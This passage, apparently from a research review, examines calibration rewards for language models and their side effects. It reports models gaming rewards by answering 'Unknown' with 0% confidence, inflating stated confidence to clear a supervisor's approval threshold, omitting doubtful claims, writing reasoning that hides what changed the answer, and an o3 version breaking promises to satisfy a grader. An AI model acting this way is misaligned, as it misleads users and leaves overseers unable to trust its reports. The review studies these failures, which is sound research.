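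The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on four question sets with various rewards. One set was a version of HotpotQA in which they had removed two of the sources supplied with each question, sometimes including ones that the model needed. The table shows accuracy on this set:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
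| Correctness and Brier penalty, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the double Brier penalty reduced accuracy by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. This fits the formula, which scores a deliberate error above a real attempt when the chance of success is below 50%, as it more often is on harder questions. The logarithmic penalty favors deliberate errors up to a higher chance of success, and it reduced accuracy more at every difficulty level. By the end of training, models with hackable rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

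When rewarded only for calibration, with either a Brier or a logarithmic score, the model answered no more than 0.03% of questions correctly on any of the four sets, at any level of difficulty.

The formula does not predict when a model will learn to exploit the reward. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, the double Brier penalty left accuracy on hard problems almost unchanged, at 31.9% compared with 32.3% with a reward for correctness alone, although deliberate errors should have earned more reward on many of them. On DeepMath-103K, a harder set, the same penalty reduced accuracy almost to zero, even on the easy problems that the correctness-only model solved 53% of the time. Perhaps so many attempts failed early in training that the model stopped attempting correct solutions before it could improve, but Tan and colleagues leave the cause to future research.

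Damani and colleagues also had mixed results with a logarithmic penalty. In a simple guessing game, their model almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, but the instructions had offered this option, so the model did not have to discover it. On HotpotQA, where the instructions did not offer it, accuracy was 59.5% and the researchers saw no hacking.

### Hacking or abstaining

Whether answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence is a failure depends on what the developer wants. Tan and colleagues count it as a wrong answer. With the double Brier penalty, it earns a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever the attempt's chance of being right is below 50%. The same is true of "I don't know" under Kalai and colleagues' scoring with a threshold of 50%, where it is the intended behavior. A user may well prefer "Unknown" to an answer with a 20% chance of being right.

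But the double Brier penalty gives the same reward for "Unknown" as for an invented answer with 0% confidence, and the invented answer will mislead anyone who overlooks the stated confidence. A model that stops attempting hard questions may also stop learning to solve them, a problem Damani and colleagues raise about rewards for abstaining. If developers want a model to abstain, scoring abstention separately is safer than relying on the confidence penalty to produce it.

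Tan and colleagues trained only small models: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B on two of the question sets, and Gemma 4 E2B on one. Larger models might be quicker to find errors that raise their reward, or there might be fewer questions on which an error does so. The experiments also cover only questions whose answers are completely right or completely wrong. If the automatic grader makes mistakes, the model will learn to predict how an answer will be graded instead of whether it is true, as may have happened with people who earned money for matching an answer key.

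### Choosing which mistakes cost more

Tan and colleagues also show that penalties with a threshold and rewards for stated confidence belong to the same family. In their account, a model takes many quizzes at once, each with a different threshold t. A stated confidence of 80% counts as an answer in every quiz where t is below 80% and as an abstention in the others. The model's reward is the weighted sum of its quiz scores, and the developer chooses the weight for each threshold.

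With weights of 2(1 − t), the total is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. Other weights also produce proper rewards that never make deliberate errors pay, but they differ in how heavily they punish overconfidence and underconfidence. If all thresholds get the same weight, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). The table shows how much a model with a 70% chance of success loses on average by misstating it:

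| Stated confidence | Loss with Damani and colleagues' reward | Loss with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.13 |

This choice affects the result of training even though honesty earns the most under both rewards. Training rarely finds the best possible behavior, and the penalties influence which behavior the model learns instead. Models that Tan and colleagues trained with heavier penalties for overconfidence were generally less overconfident, while those trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident.

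A heavier penalty can reduce accuracy. On easy problems in DeepMath-103K, Qwen2.5-3B reached 33% accuracy with equal weights, compared with 53% when rewarded for correctness alone and 51% with Damani and colleagues' reward. Under the equal-weight reward, a model never gains by making a deliberate error, so reward hacking cannot explain the lower accuracy. Even when a proof shows that effort earns the most reward, a model may learn less from one reward than from another.

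### Improper confidence rewards

A penalty on the absolute gap between forecast and outcome pushes a forecaster to report 0% or 100%, and it does the same to a model's stated confidence. With a chance p of being right and a stated confidence of c, the average gap is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c.

This expression is linear in c, so its minimum is at one end of the range. The best report is 100% if p is above 50% and 0% if p is below 50%.

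Adding a point for correctness does not help, because the point does not depend on the stated confidence c. It also gives the model no incentive to answer hard questions correctly. If the chance of success p is below 50%, the model does best to state 0% confidence, which earns p − p = 0 on average, the same as a deliberate error.

The problem comes from comparing the model's stated confidence with a single outcome. If the developer could compare it with the model's true success rate on the question instead, the gap would be smallest when the model stated that rate.

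A proper score can also fail if the training algorithm applies it to the wrong number. All the rewards above score a confidence that the model states separately from its answer. A developer might instead score the probability with which the model chose its answer. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, shows what goes wrong. Suppose a model picks one of three options at random according to its own probabilities, and the reward is 1 minus the Brier score of the chosen option's probability:

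| Option | Probability of choosing it | Reward when chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 |
| Wrong | 30% | 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 |
| Wrong | 10% | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 |

The least likely wrong option gets the highest reward because its 10% probability is close to the ideal of 0%. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm makes well-rewarded choices more likely, so it raises a probability that should stay low. Yuan proves that a wrong option never gets a lower reward than the right one under this scheme. With only two options, both always get the same reward, so the model learns nothing.

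In one run, this reward cut accuracy from 63.6% to 11.1% on questions whose answers lie on an ordered scale. Accuracy does not collapse this way if the algorithm calculates how a small change in the probability would change the same score, then adjusts the probability accordingly. A model that chooses a wrong option then becomes less likely to choose it again. Yuan used small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but the proof does not depend on model size.

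## What a calibration reward does not score

Suppose someone asks a language model about a rash. The model replies that it is definitely eczema, recommends a cream and states 55% confidence in the diagnosis. Damani and colleagues' reward, which combines a point for correctness with a Brier penalty, depends only on the diagnosis and the stated confidence. The model would get the same reward if it wrote that the rash might be eczema, listed the cream's side effects or explained more faithfully how it reached its answer.

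Training can still change the unscored parts of a response, including its wording and reasoning. Reinforcement learning makes the whole of a well-rewarded response more likely, unless the developer applies the reward only to the confidence, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did. Training that improves the confidence numbers might therefore improve the wording, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

### Hedging in words

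In models without a calibration reward, hedging words are often a better guide to accuracy than stated confidence numbers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* compared the two in 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, using a second model to convert hedges such as "probably" into a level of confidence. The hedges were better calibrated than the stated numbers and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But many of the small models' answers ignored the instructions, and the second model rated those answers as uncertain. Many of them were also wrong, so part of the hedges' advantage among small models was accidental.

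Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, also found that hedges were better calibrated than stated numbers, in tests covering seven languages. The two studies' results differed for the probabilities that models assign to their answers. These were the best-calibrated measure in the seven-language study but were worse calibrated than hedges in the study of 80 models. This may be because Terranova and colleagues used the probability of the answer letter alone, whereas the other study averaged over the whole response.

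Hedges are hard to score because readers interpret them differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives the example of "I believe the answer is apple", which one reader could reasonably take to mean 30% confidence and another 70%. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers what range of confidence an expression conveyed, and the average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Japanese speakers also read strong expressions of confidence as weaker than speakers of the other languages did. Even a model whose numerical confidence is perfectly calibrated could not choose words that convey that confidence accurately to every reader.

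*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' wording reflects their own uncertainty. It measured a model's confidence in a claim by how far the model's other answers to the same question supported it. A second model rated how decisively the original answer stated the claim, from 0 to 1. If a model flatly states a claim that only 60% of its other answers support, the gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.4. The overall score is 1 minus the average gap, with each level of confidence counting equally, so a model that never hedges scores about 0.5.

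The 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 without special instructions, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each set of questions. Models did not reliably word their answers better on the question sets where their confidence was better calibrated.

Liu and colleagues then added existing calibration methods to a prompt that asked for uncertainty. One method has the model list facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence. Scores fell from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.17 and 0.29, so a method designed to improve calibration can coincide with much less faithful wording. Another method lowered scores to between 0.10 and 0.17, but it only estimates confidence from word probabilities, so the fall may come from the new estimate rather than from a change in wording. Neither method uses a reward, so these results do not show that a calibration reward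 would have the same effect.

Developers can reward words directly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with Damani and colleagues' reward. The model stated a percentage in one version and chose "low", "medium" or "high" in another. The last two columns show how often the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one.

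| Format | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | Ranking, mathematics | Ranking, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.14 | 0.33 | 82% | 69% |
| Three labels | 0.18 | 0.24 | 74% | 64% |

The labels were better calibrated on other tasks, although three levels cannot separate answers as finely as percentages can. The experiment does not show whether a model that learns to state good percentages will also stop writing "definitely", because the model learned each format from its own reward and a label in a fixed place differs from a hedge in a sentence.

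Before training, Qwen3-8B stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than one response in twenty, and reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model produces. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by first training the model on examples that covered the whole range of confidence. They report that this also improved calibration when they estimated confidence from the model's probabilities or from agreement among repeated answers. This suggests that some of the benefit may extend beyond the stated number, though not necessarily to the words a user reads.

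Other researchers work on how models word their uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to train models to use hedges that match a numerical estimate of their confidence, and *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) targets both numerical and verbal expressions of uncertainty. Such methods exist because researchers can't assume that a model's wording will match its numerical confidence. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), researchers have generally studied hedging, stated confidence and abstention separately, which makes it hard to tell whether improving one affects the others.

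### Long answers and missing claims

A reader learns little about a long answer from a single confidence score. Suppose a biography makes ten claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a model that states 35% confidence in the whole biography is well calibrated. But a biography with nine certain claims and one that is 35% likely to be right would get the same score, so the reader cannot tell from it which claims to check.

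*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model split its answer into separate claims and state its confidence in each. Training first matches the stated confidence to the claims' accuracy and then rewards factual answers, and the model can leave out claims it is unsure of. In tests on biographies, the share of correct claims was up to 39.9% higher than with other training methods. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to give a confidence score for each sentence. Both methods directly train confidence scores for claims or sentences, so they do not show whether a model trained to give one score per short answer would give accurate scores for the parts of a long one.

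Scoring every claim creates a new problem, because the model can lower its average penalty by leaving out the claims it is less sure of. Suppose a model writing a biography has five facts that it is 95% sure of and five that it is 60% sure of, and it reports its confidence honestly. The expected Brier penalty is 0.0475 for each of the surer facts and 0.24 for each of the others. Leaving out the less certain five lowers the average expected penalty from 0.144 to 0.0475. A model rewarded only for a low average penalty would do best by writing short biographies that contain only obvious facts.

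The developer can prevent this by also rewarding coverage. *Think Through Uncertainty* reports that its method improved accuracy without lowering factual recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes. *LoVeC* presents it as an advantage of reinforcement learning that the model can revise a sentence to suit its score. This is an advantage if the model replaces a doubtful claim with a better one, but not if it drops a warning that the reader needed.

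Stated confidence and the decision to answer are already connected in some models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped predict when models would abstain, even after controlling for their answer probabilities. The raw confidence scores had an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27, which a simple rescaling cut to 0.032 or less. Rescaling happens after the model has answered, so it cannot affect what the model leaves out, but training the model to state different numbers might change that, for better or worse.

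### Questions without an answer key

A Brier penalty compares a model's stated confidence with an outcome. No outcome will settle whether a novel is good or a tax is fair, so a calibration reward cannot score a model's confidence on such questions. All the training experiments described here used questions with known answers, so they give no reason to expect a model that learns caution about trivia to be equally cautious about the fairness of a tax.

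Liu and colleagues' score compares how certain a model's wording is with how much its own answers agree, so it does not need an answer key. It could reveal a model that defends a tax in one conversation, condemns it in the next and sounds certain both times. But a model that always gave the same one-sided verdict would score well if it sounded certain.

### When high confidence earns autonomy

A model's stated confidence may also affect rewards other than its calibration score. Suppose a model that edits software must state how likely a change is to work, and a supervisor approves the change only if the stated chance is at least 80%. If the model earns reward for completing changes, it has an incentive to state 80%.

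*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this situation. It assumes that the true chance of success is available to the model but not to the supervisor, and that on some tasks the most useful action falls short of the supervisor's threshold. The model's reward combines a proper score for its stated confidence with a bonus for acting after approval. This score applies to every task, including those the supervisor blocks, although in practice a blocked action often has no result to score.

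Lovén and colleagues prove that a model cannot always choose the most useful action, report its chance of success honestly and act without asking. Suppose the supervisor blocks any action with a reported chance of success below 80%, and the most useful action has a 60% chance. To get approval, the model must exaggerate or choose a safer, less useful action. The proof follows almost directly from the assumptions. Also, a model that reports 60% and waits for permission may be doing what its developers want.

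The more useful result shows when exaggeration pays. Let p be the true chance of success, t the threshold and b the value of approval, measured against a Brier penalty with a weight of 1. Reporting t instead of p raises the expected penalty by (t − p)², so exaggeration pays when

b > (t − p)².

With a threshold of 80% and a bonus of 0.01:

| True chance of success | Extra penalty for reporting 80% | Net gain from exaggerating |
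|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.04 | −0.03 |

A supervisor who knows the size of the bonus can allow for this by raising the threshold. At a threshold of 90%, the model gains from exaggerating only when the true chance is above 80%, so she approves the right actions. But the model now misreports every true chance between 80% and 90% as 90%. If the bonus is above 0.04, she will approve some actions with a true chance below 80% even at a threshold of 100%.

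The impossibility result depends on a strict definition of calibration, under which every report must equal the true chance of success. Suppose half of a model's tasks have a 95% chance of success and half have a 75% chance. If the model always reports 85%, it succeeds 85% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, and every task clears the 80% threshold. The supervisor cannot tell from these reports which tasks are riskier, and a developer who checks only ECE will not notice the problem. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not hold under the weaker definition of calibration that ECE measures.

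Rewarding exaggeration does not guarantee that training will produce it. If approval requires a reported confidence above some sharp threshold, a model that honestly reports 70% may gain nothing by moving to 71%, so an algorithm that tries only small changes may never find the bonus. If the chance of approval rises gradually with the reported number, even small exaggerations increase the reward. For example, if the chance of approval equals the stated confidence, the best report is p + b/2, where p is the honest confidence and b is the bonus, so a bonus of 0.1 adds five percentage points.

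Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen2.5-7B with 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. Without training the model, they generated 32 answers to each task and selected the one with the highest payoff, which combined a Brier score (lower is better) with a bonus for confidence above a threshold. Without the bonus, selection halved the Brier score compared with taking a single answer. When the bonus had four times the weight of the Brier score, the selected answers' Brier score was 41% worse than without the bonus. On tasks where the model usually fell short of a 70% threshold, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% of answers taken without selection. Two other models showed the same pattern.

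This confirms the arithmetic of the payoff more than it shows how models behave. The selection rule included the bonus, so it was bound to favor answers above the threshold. The researchers measured confidence by the average probability of the words in an answer because the model's stated numbers were unusable. In an earlier version of the experiment, the model stated 100% confidence in 93% of the selected answers and 95% confidence in the rest. We still don't know whether a model would learn to exaggerate during reinforcement learning.

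As one remedy, Lovén and colleagues propose taking the confidence from a separate model that is not rewarded for approval. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict which answers were right, and it could be used for this. Using a separate model would remove the reason to exaggerate, though the supervisor would still block actions with a low chance of success. Another remedy is to hand such tasks to a person or a more capable system, but this requires some way to enforce honest reports.

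### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect the event it is about. If a trusted model publicly forecasts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Lovén and colleagues group their problem with this one, which Oesterheld and colleagues studied in 2023.

The usual argument for the Brier score does not apply here, because it assumes that the report c cannot change the true chance p. Suppose instead that the bank's chance of failure is 20% if the model's report is 0% and rises linearly to 80% if the report is 100%, so that p = 0.2 + 0.6c.

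| Reported chance of failure | Resulting chance of failure | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Only a report of 50% matches the bank's resulting chance of failure, and it has the worst expected score. A model can score better by reporting 100%, which makes failure more likely and therefore easier to predict. Reporting 0% scores equally well and makes the bank safer, but the model gets no extra reward for choosing it over 100%.

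Developers can avoid this during training by scoring forecasts of past events, or by keeping forecasts secret until the result is known. The problem returns if they keep training a model on the results of forecasts that people have acted on.

### Reasoning that justifies an answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may justify an answer the model would have given anyway. Williams and colleagues described such motivated reasoning in language models in 2024. Howe and Carroll found in 2025 that models' written reasoning came to justify rewarded behavior during training.

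*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested whether researchers can detect motivated reasoning from a model's internal activity. Mirtaheri and Belkin gave three models (4 to 8 billion parameters) multiple-choice questions from four sets, with and without a hint pointing to one option. The hint was an expert's suggestion, a label in the text marking the correct choice, or an answer that the model appeared to have given already. If the model switched to the hinted option, they classed its reasoning as motivated. They excluded responses that openly mentioned the expert or the label.

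They then fitted probes to predict from the model's internal activity whether it would switch. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes scored a case where it switched above one where it didn't 65% to 82% of the time; guessing would get 50%. In a test limited to responses that chose the hinted option, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the full reasoning. Probes that used the model's activity after it finished reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

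Another probe predicted which option the hint had favored. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with an expert's suggestion, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and recovered to 95% near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it settles on an answer, even when its written reasoning never mentions the hint.

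These results show that the reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer. They are weaker evidence of motivated reasoning in the sense used for people, since a model that follows an expert's suggestion may simply be treating it as evidence. The early probes may also have detected the model's uncertainty, because a hint should change an uncertain answer more easily. Mirtaheri and Belkin do not determine which features the probes rely on.

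A calibration reward would not prevent this kind of reasoning. Suppose the expert's suggestions are right 80% of the time. A model could follow every suggestion, invent a justification that never mentions the expert, and state 80% confidence. Its calibration would be perfect. If the suggestions became less reliable after training, the model might continue to state 80%, and readers could not tell from its reasoning that the answer depended on the expert's suggestions.

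### Testing for relocation in models

To show that a calibration reward moves a fault elsewhere, researchers need two copies of a model that differ only in whether training includes that reward. They can then compare outputs that the reward does not score, as Khanna and Sood did with people paid for only one of two judgements.

| Output | Fault without a calibration reward | Effect of adding a calibration reward |
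|---|---|---|
| Short answers, with a point for correctness | Errors | Little change in accuracy in the training domain with Damani and colleagues' reward |
| Hedging in sentences | Too few hedges for the model's uncertainty | No direct test |
| Confidence in parts of a long answer | One number hides which claims are doubtful | No direct test of transfer from short answers |
| Choice of claims | Omissions | No direct test |
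| Written reasoning | Sometimes omits what changed the answer | No direct test |
| Questions without a checkable answer | Not measured in these studies | No direct test |

The clearest case of relocation is still the collapse in accuracy when developers reward only confidence. The exaggeration that Lovén and colleagues describe has a different cause, because the bonus for approval distorts the number that the calibration reward is meant to keep accurate. Poor hedging and rationalized reasoning both occur in models without a calibration reward, so finding them in a model trained with one would show only that they had persisted.

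Damani and colleagues have already trained suitable pairs of models, one rewarded for correctness alone and the other for calibration as well. As a first test, researchers could have both answer the same questions in ordinary prose, without asking for a confidence score, and compare how often each sounds certain when it is wrong.

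## How far the human findings apply to trained models

The experiments on people suggest a prediction about models, which rests on an analogy:

- Paying people for accuracy leaves some of their bias in place and occasionally moves it to another judgement.
- Rewards act on models as payments act on people.
- Calibration rewards will therefore leave some bias in models, or move it.

The evidence supports the claim that paying people for accuracy relocates their motivated reasoning rather than removing it, though it shows much more strongly that the bias persists than that it moves elsewhere. Extending this claim to trained models is doubtful because a payment is an offer to someone who already has motives and decides how to respond, whereas a training reward changes the system itself over many trials. If the analogy between payments and training rewards fails, the claim may still be true of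 models, but only experiments on models can support it.

### Offering money to a model

Researchers can also promise a model a reward in the prompt, without any training. In *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), 23 models attempted eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. They averaged 68.1% correct when told there was no payment and 68.6% when promised $0.50 per correct answer, a difference that could be due to chance. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that neither tips nor threats reliably improved performance on difficult benchmarks.

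Models that write out their reasoning can increase their effort by reasoning for longer. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), gpt-oss-20b wrote about 550 more characters of hidden reasoning when the prompt rewarded caution than when it rewarded confidence. Belotti and colleagues argue that a model always makes its maximum effort, because its architecture fixes how it processes a prompt. That claim is too strong for models that write out their reasoning. They also capped the length of each response, including the reasoning, which limited how much extra effort a model could make.

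However, an offer can change what a model reports. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked models to label details such as a person's occupation from a short text alone, and to answer "cannot determine" if the text gave no evidence. Some texts used a celebrity's name but described an ordinary person. GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes filled in the celebrity's real details, and promising a bonus for specific labels raised the rate of these errors by 12.4 percentage points. Warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place raised it by 8.7 points, so even pressure to be accurate made the labels less faithful to the text. The model has no use for a bonus, and the promise may have served as a hint about which answers the researchers wanted.

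A prompt can offer a more precise incentive by stating a scoring rule. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose, though not enough. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of smaller open models. A correct answer earned 1 point, an error earned 0 and abstaining earned t, so a higher t should have led to more abstention, but raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention by 5.5 percentage points. Adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention at t = 0.75 from 20% to 91%, but abstention still did not increase with t.

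Poor self-knowledge cannot fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold t. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

### What training can do that an offer cannot

A football fan who wants a $50 prize has to notice his own bias and know which way to correct it. Training requires neither, because the algorithm scores many responses and strengthens the ones that do well. It can therefore lower a model's confidence even if the model has no information about its own overconfidence. This is a reason to expect more from rewards in training than from payments to people, and the large improvements that Damani and colleagues obtained in their training domains are consistent with it.

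Models also get far more practice. The store managers whom Huffman and colleagues studied learned their rank once a quarter, or eight times in two years. A single small training run in Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, scored 12,096 responses. Years of bonuses may shape people too, so the difference is partly one of degree. *Two notions of a goal* points out that people keep learning while they act, whereas a model with a training cut-off stops learning when its training ends and only acts after that.

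Training does not always work, though. Terven and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B for answering or abstaining according to a stated threshold, but none of the variations they tried brought a consistent gain. They had more success with a separate selector trained to predict which of the original model's answers were right. On TriviaQA, the selector accepted more answers than a filter based on the model's own recalibrated confidence (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller share of the accepted answers were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). Each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, so a longer run might have done better.

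Training can fit a model closely to whatever the developer scores. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on the correct decisions for two thresholds. The model did not follow other thresholds consistently, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. Moon used target decisions instead of a reward, but a reward that covers only some situations also leaves the model untrained for the others.

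In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of what the designer wants. They show that a reward that leaves out some of what the designer wants is usually hackable. Suppose a developer values accurate confidence numbers and honest wording equally but scores only the numbers. A change in the model improves the numbers from 60 to 70 out of 100 and worsens the wording from 80 to 50. The reward rises by 10 while the total value falls from 140 to 120, so training favors the change, though it might never come across it.

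### Being shaped by a reward and wanting it

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a system trained with rewards need not pursue them. If a developer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, the reward strengthens whatever processing led to the action, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. The robot may learn to seek out trash without aiming to have the button pressed. Similarly, a model could learn to state 60% confidence on obscure questions without representing the Brier score used to train it.

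If Turner is right, relocation has a different cause in models than in people. Khanna and Sood's participants criticized a study after admitting its unwelcome result, presumably because payment hadn't changed their political loyalties. A model trained with a calibration reward need not have any similar preference. Rewarding only confidence destroyed accuracy in Damani and colleagues' experiment because the reward itself favored wrong answers.

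Turner has since accepted that language models complicate his argument, because they learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins. That training could then strengthen reasoning about how to earn rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise.

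| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behavior depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a model that acts on its beliefs about rewards. It does not refute Turner, because the model might follow the grader as a means to some other end, and Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish this from following the grader as an end in itself.

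Such a model is more like a person paid for accuracy. Its probabilities might be better calibrated when it predicts that a grader will score them, much as a fan might give up a loyal forecast only when there is a prize for accuracy. Højmark and colleagues did not test calibration, so this is a conjecture.

### Alexander's theory of misapplied reinforcement

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander goes in the opposite direction, using reinforcement learning from models to explain human bias. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 post, he imagines someone who travels to lion country and gets mauled. The pain should make the brain less likely to produce such plans. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, and if the visual system learned from pleasure and pain in the same way, it would learn not to see lions. Alexander concludes that some brain regions learn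 from how good or bad things feel, but that regions that have to represent the world do not learn from this in the same way.

Some actions, such as checking whether one's taxes are overdue, are meant to find something out. If bad news acts as a punishment for checking, a person learns not to check. Alexander suggests that thinking about politics involves many small choices of this kind, such as which source to read and how much weight to give an awkward fact. Motivated reasoning would then occur when brain regions that learn from reward are partly responsible for finding out what is true.

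His evidence consists of thought experiments. Some of the human studies fit the theory. People at risk of Huntington's disease avoided a test, which is an action, and managers had years to learn that flattering memories feel better. The experiments by Engelmann and colleagues fit less well. Their participants misjudged threatening patterns they could not avoid seeing, and the researchers kept changing which pattern carried the threat, so nobody had time to learn a habit of missing a particular one. To explain these results, the theory would need people to have learned a more general habit of doubting bad news, which could operate when the evidence was ambiguous.

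Alexander collected objections in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. One reader replied that reinforcement learning, done properly, compares actions given the current situation. If a lion is present, running away beats staying, so learning from reward should favor noticing the lion. Alexander agreed that this would hold for perfect reasoners. But he recalled that while on a diet, he had checked his friends' kitchen counter for brownies and avoided looking where they were most likely to be.

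Other readers argued that being eaten is far worse than being frightened, so the total reward favors seeing the lion. Alexander replied with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but never sells. The investor feels good when he sees a green arrow and bad when he sees a red one, and misreading an arrow would not lose him money later, yet he never starts seeing red arrows as green. Alexander admitted that reward might still train vision as a whole, since a change that turned one arrow green could damage the rest of the investor's sight.

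Another reader thought the delay before feedback mattered more than the type of brain region. People find out within seconds if they are wrong about a lion, within years if they are wrong about their taxes, and perhaps never if they are wrong about politics. But the football fans in *Hope Over Experience* got regular feedback and stayed optimistic all season, so quick feedback is not enough to remove optimism.

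Others argued that bias helps people persuade one another, as the experiments with debaters suggest. Alexander replied that this explains why bias might have evolved but not how the brain produces it. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* adds a case with nobody else to persuade, in which someone playing a computer game at 10 pm convinces himself that going to bed half an hour late won't matter.

Alexander's theory describes language models more literally than it describes brains. Pretraining teaches a model from prediction errors, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the same network according to reward. The theory would predict the loss of calibration that OpenAI found in GPT-4 after post-training. It would predict that reinforcement learning can also repair calibration, as it did for Damani and colleagues, only if the effect depends on what is rewarded. Their reward included the Brier score, which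 measures prediction error. Learning from reward therefore doesn't have to produce bias, but it can when answers are rewarded for being pleasing or for anything else that can diverge from the truth.

### Human experiments rerun on models

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models react to the same cues as people. It gave ten models from five companies the same information and questions used in four political studies, which had a total of 8,558 human participants and 73 experimental conditions. Some conditions encouraged directional reasoning, for example by telling people they would have to justify their party affiliation or by describing the parties as polarized. Others encouraged accuracy, for example by asking people to justify their opinions. The main experiment gave the models no political identity or personality.

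Pate and colleagues compared how support for each policy varied across conditions. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if a model and people rank the conditions in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Only three models gave enough answers in all four studies:

| Model | Energy law | Fracking and nanotubes | Oil drilling and immigration | Taxes and education |
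|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Across all ten models, only 3 of the 22 correlations that could be calculated were significantly positive, and none was strong. The models came somewhat closer to people when rating argument strength in the study of drilling and immigration, but not in the study of taxes and education.

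The cues also affected whether some models answered at all. In the energy study, Claude 3 Haiku often failed to give an opinion when the prompt encouraged directional reasoning, but not in the other conditions. A researcher who dropped the missing answers could mistake a refusal to take sides for a lack of bias.

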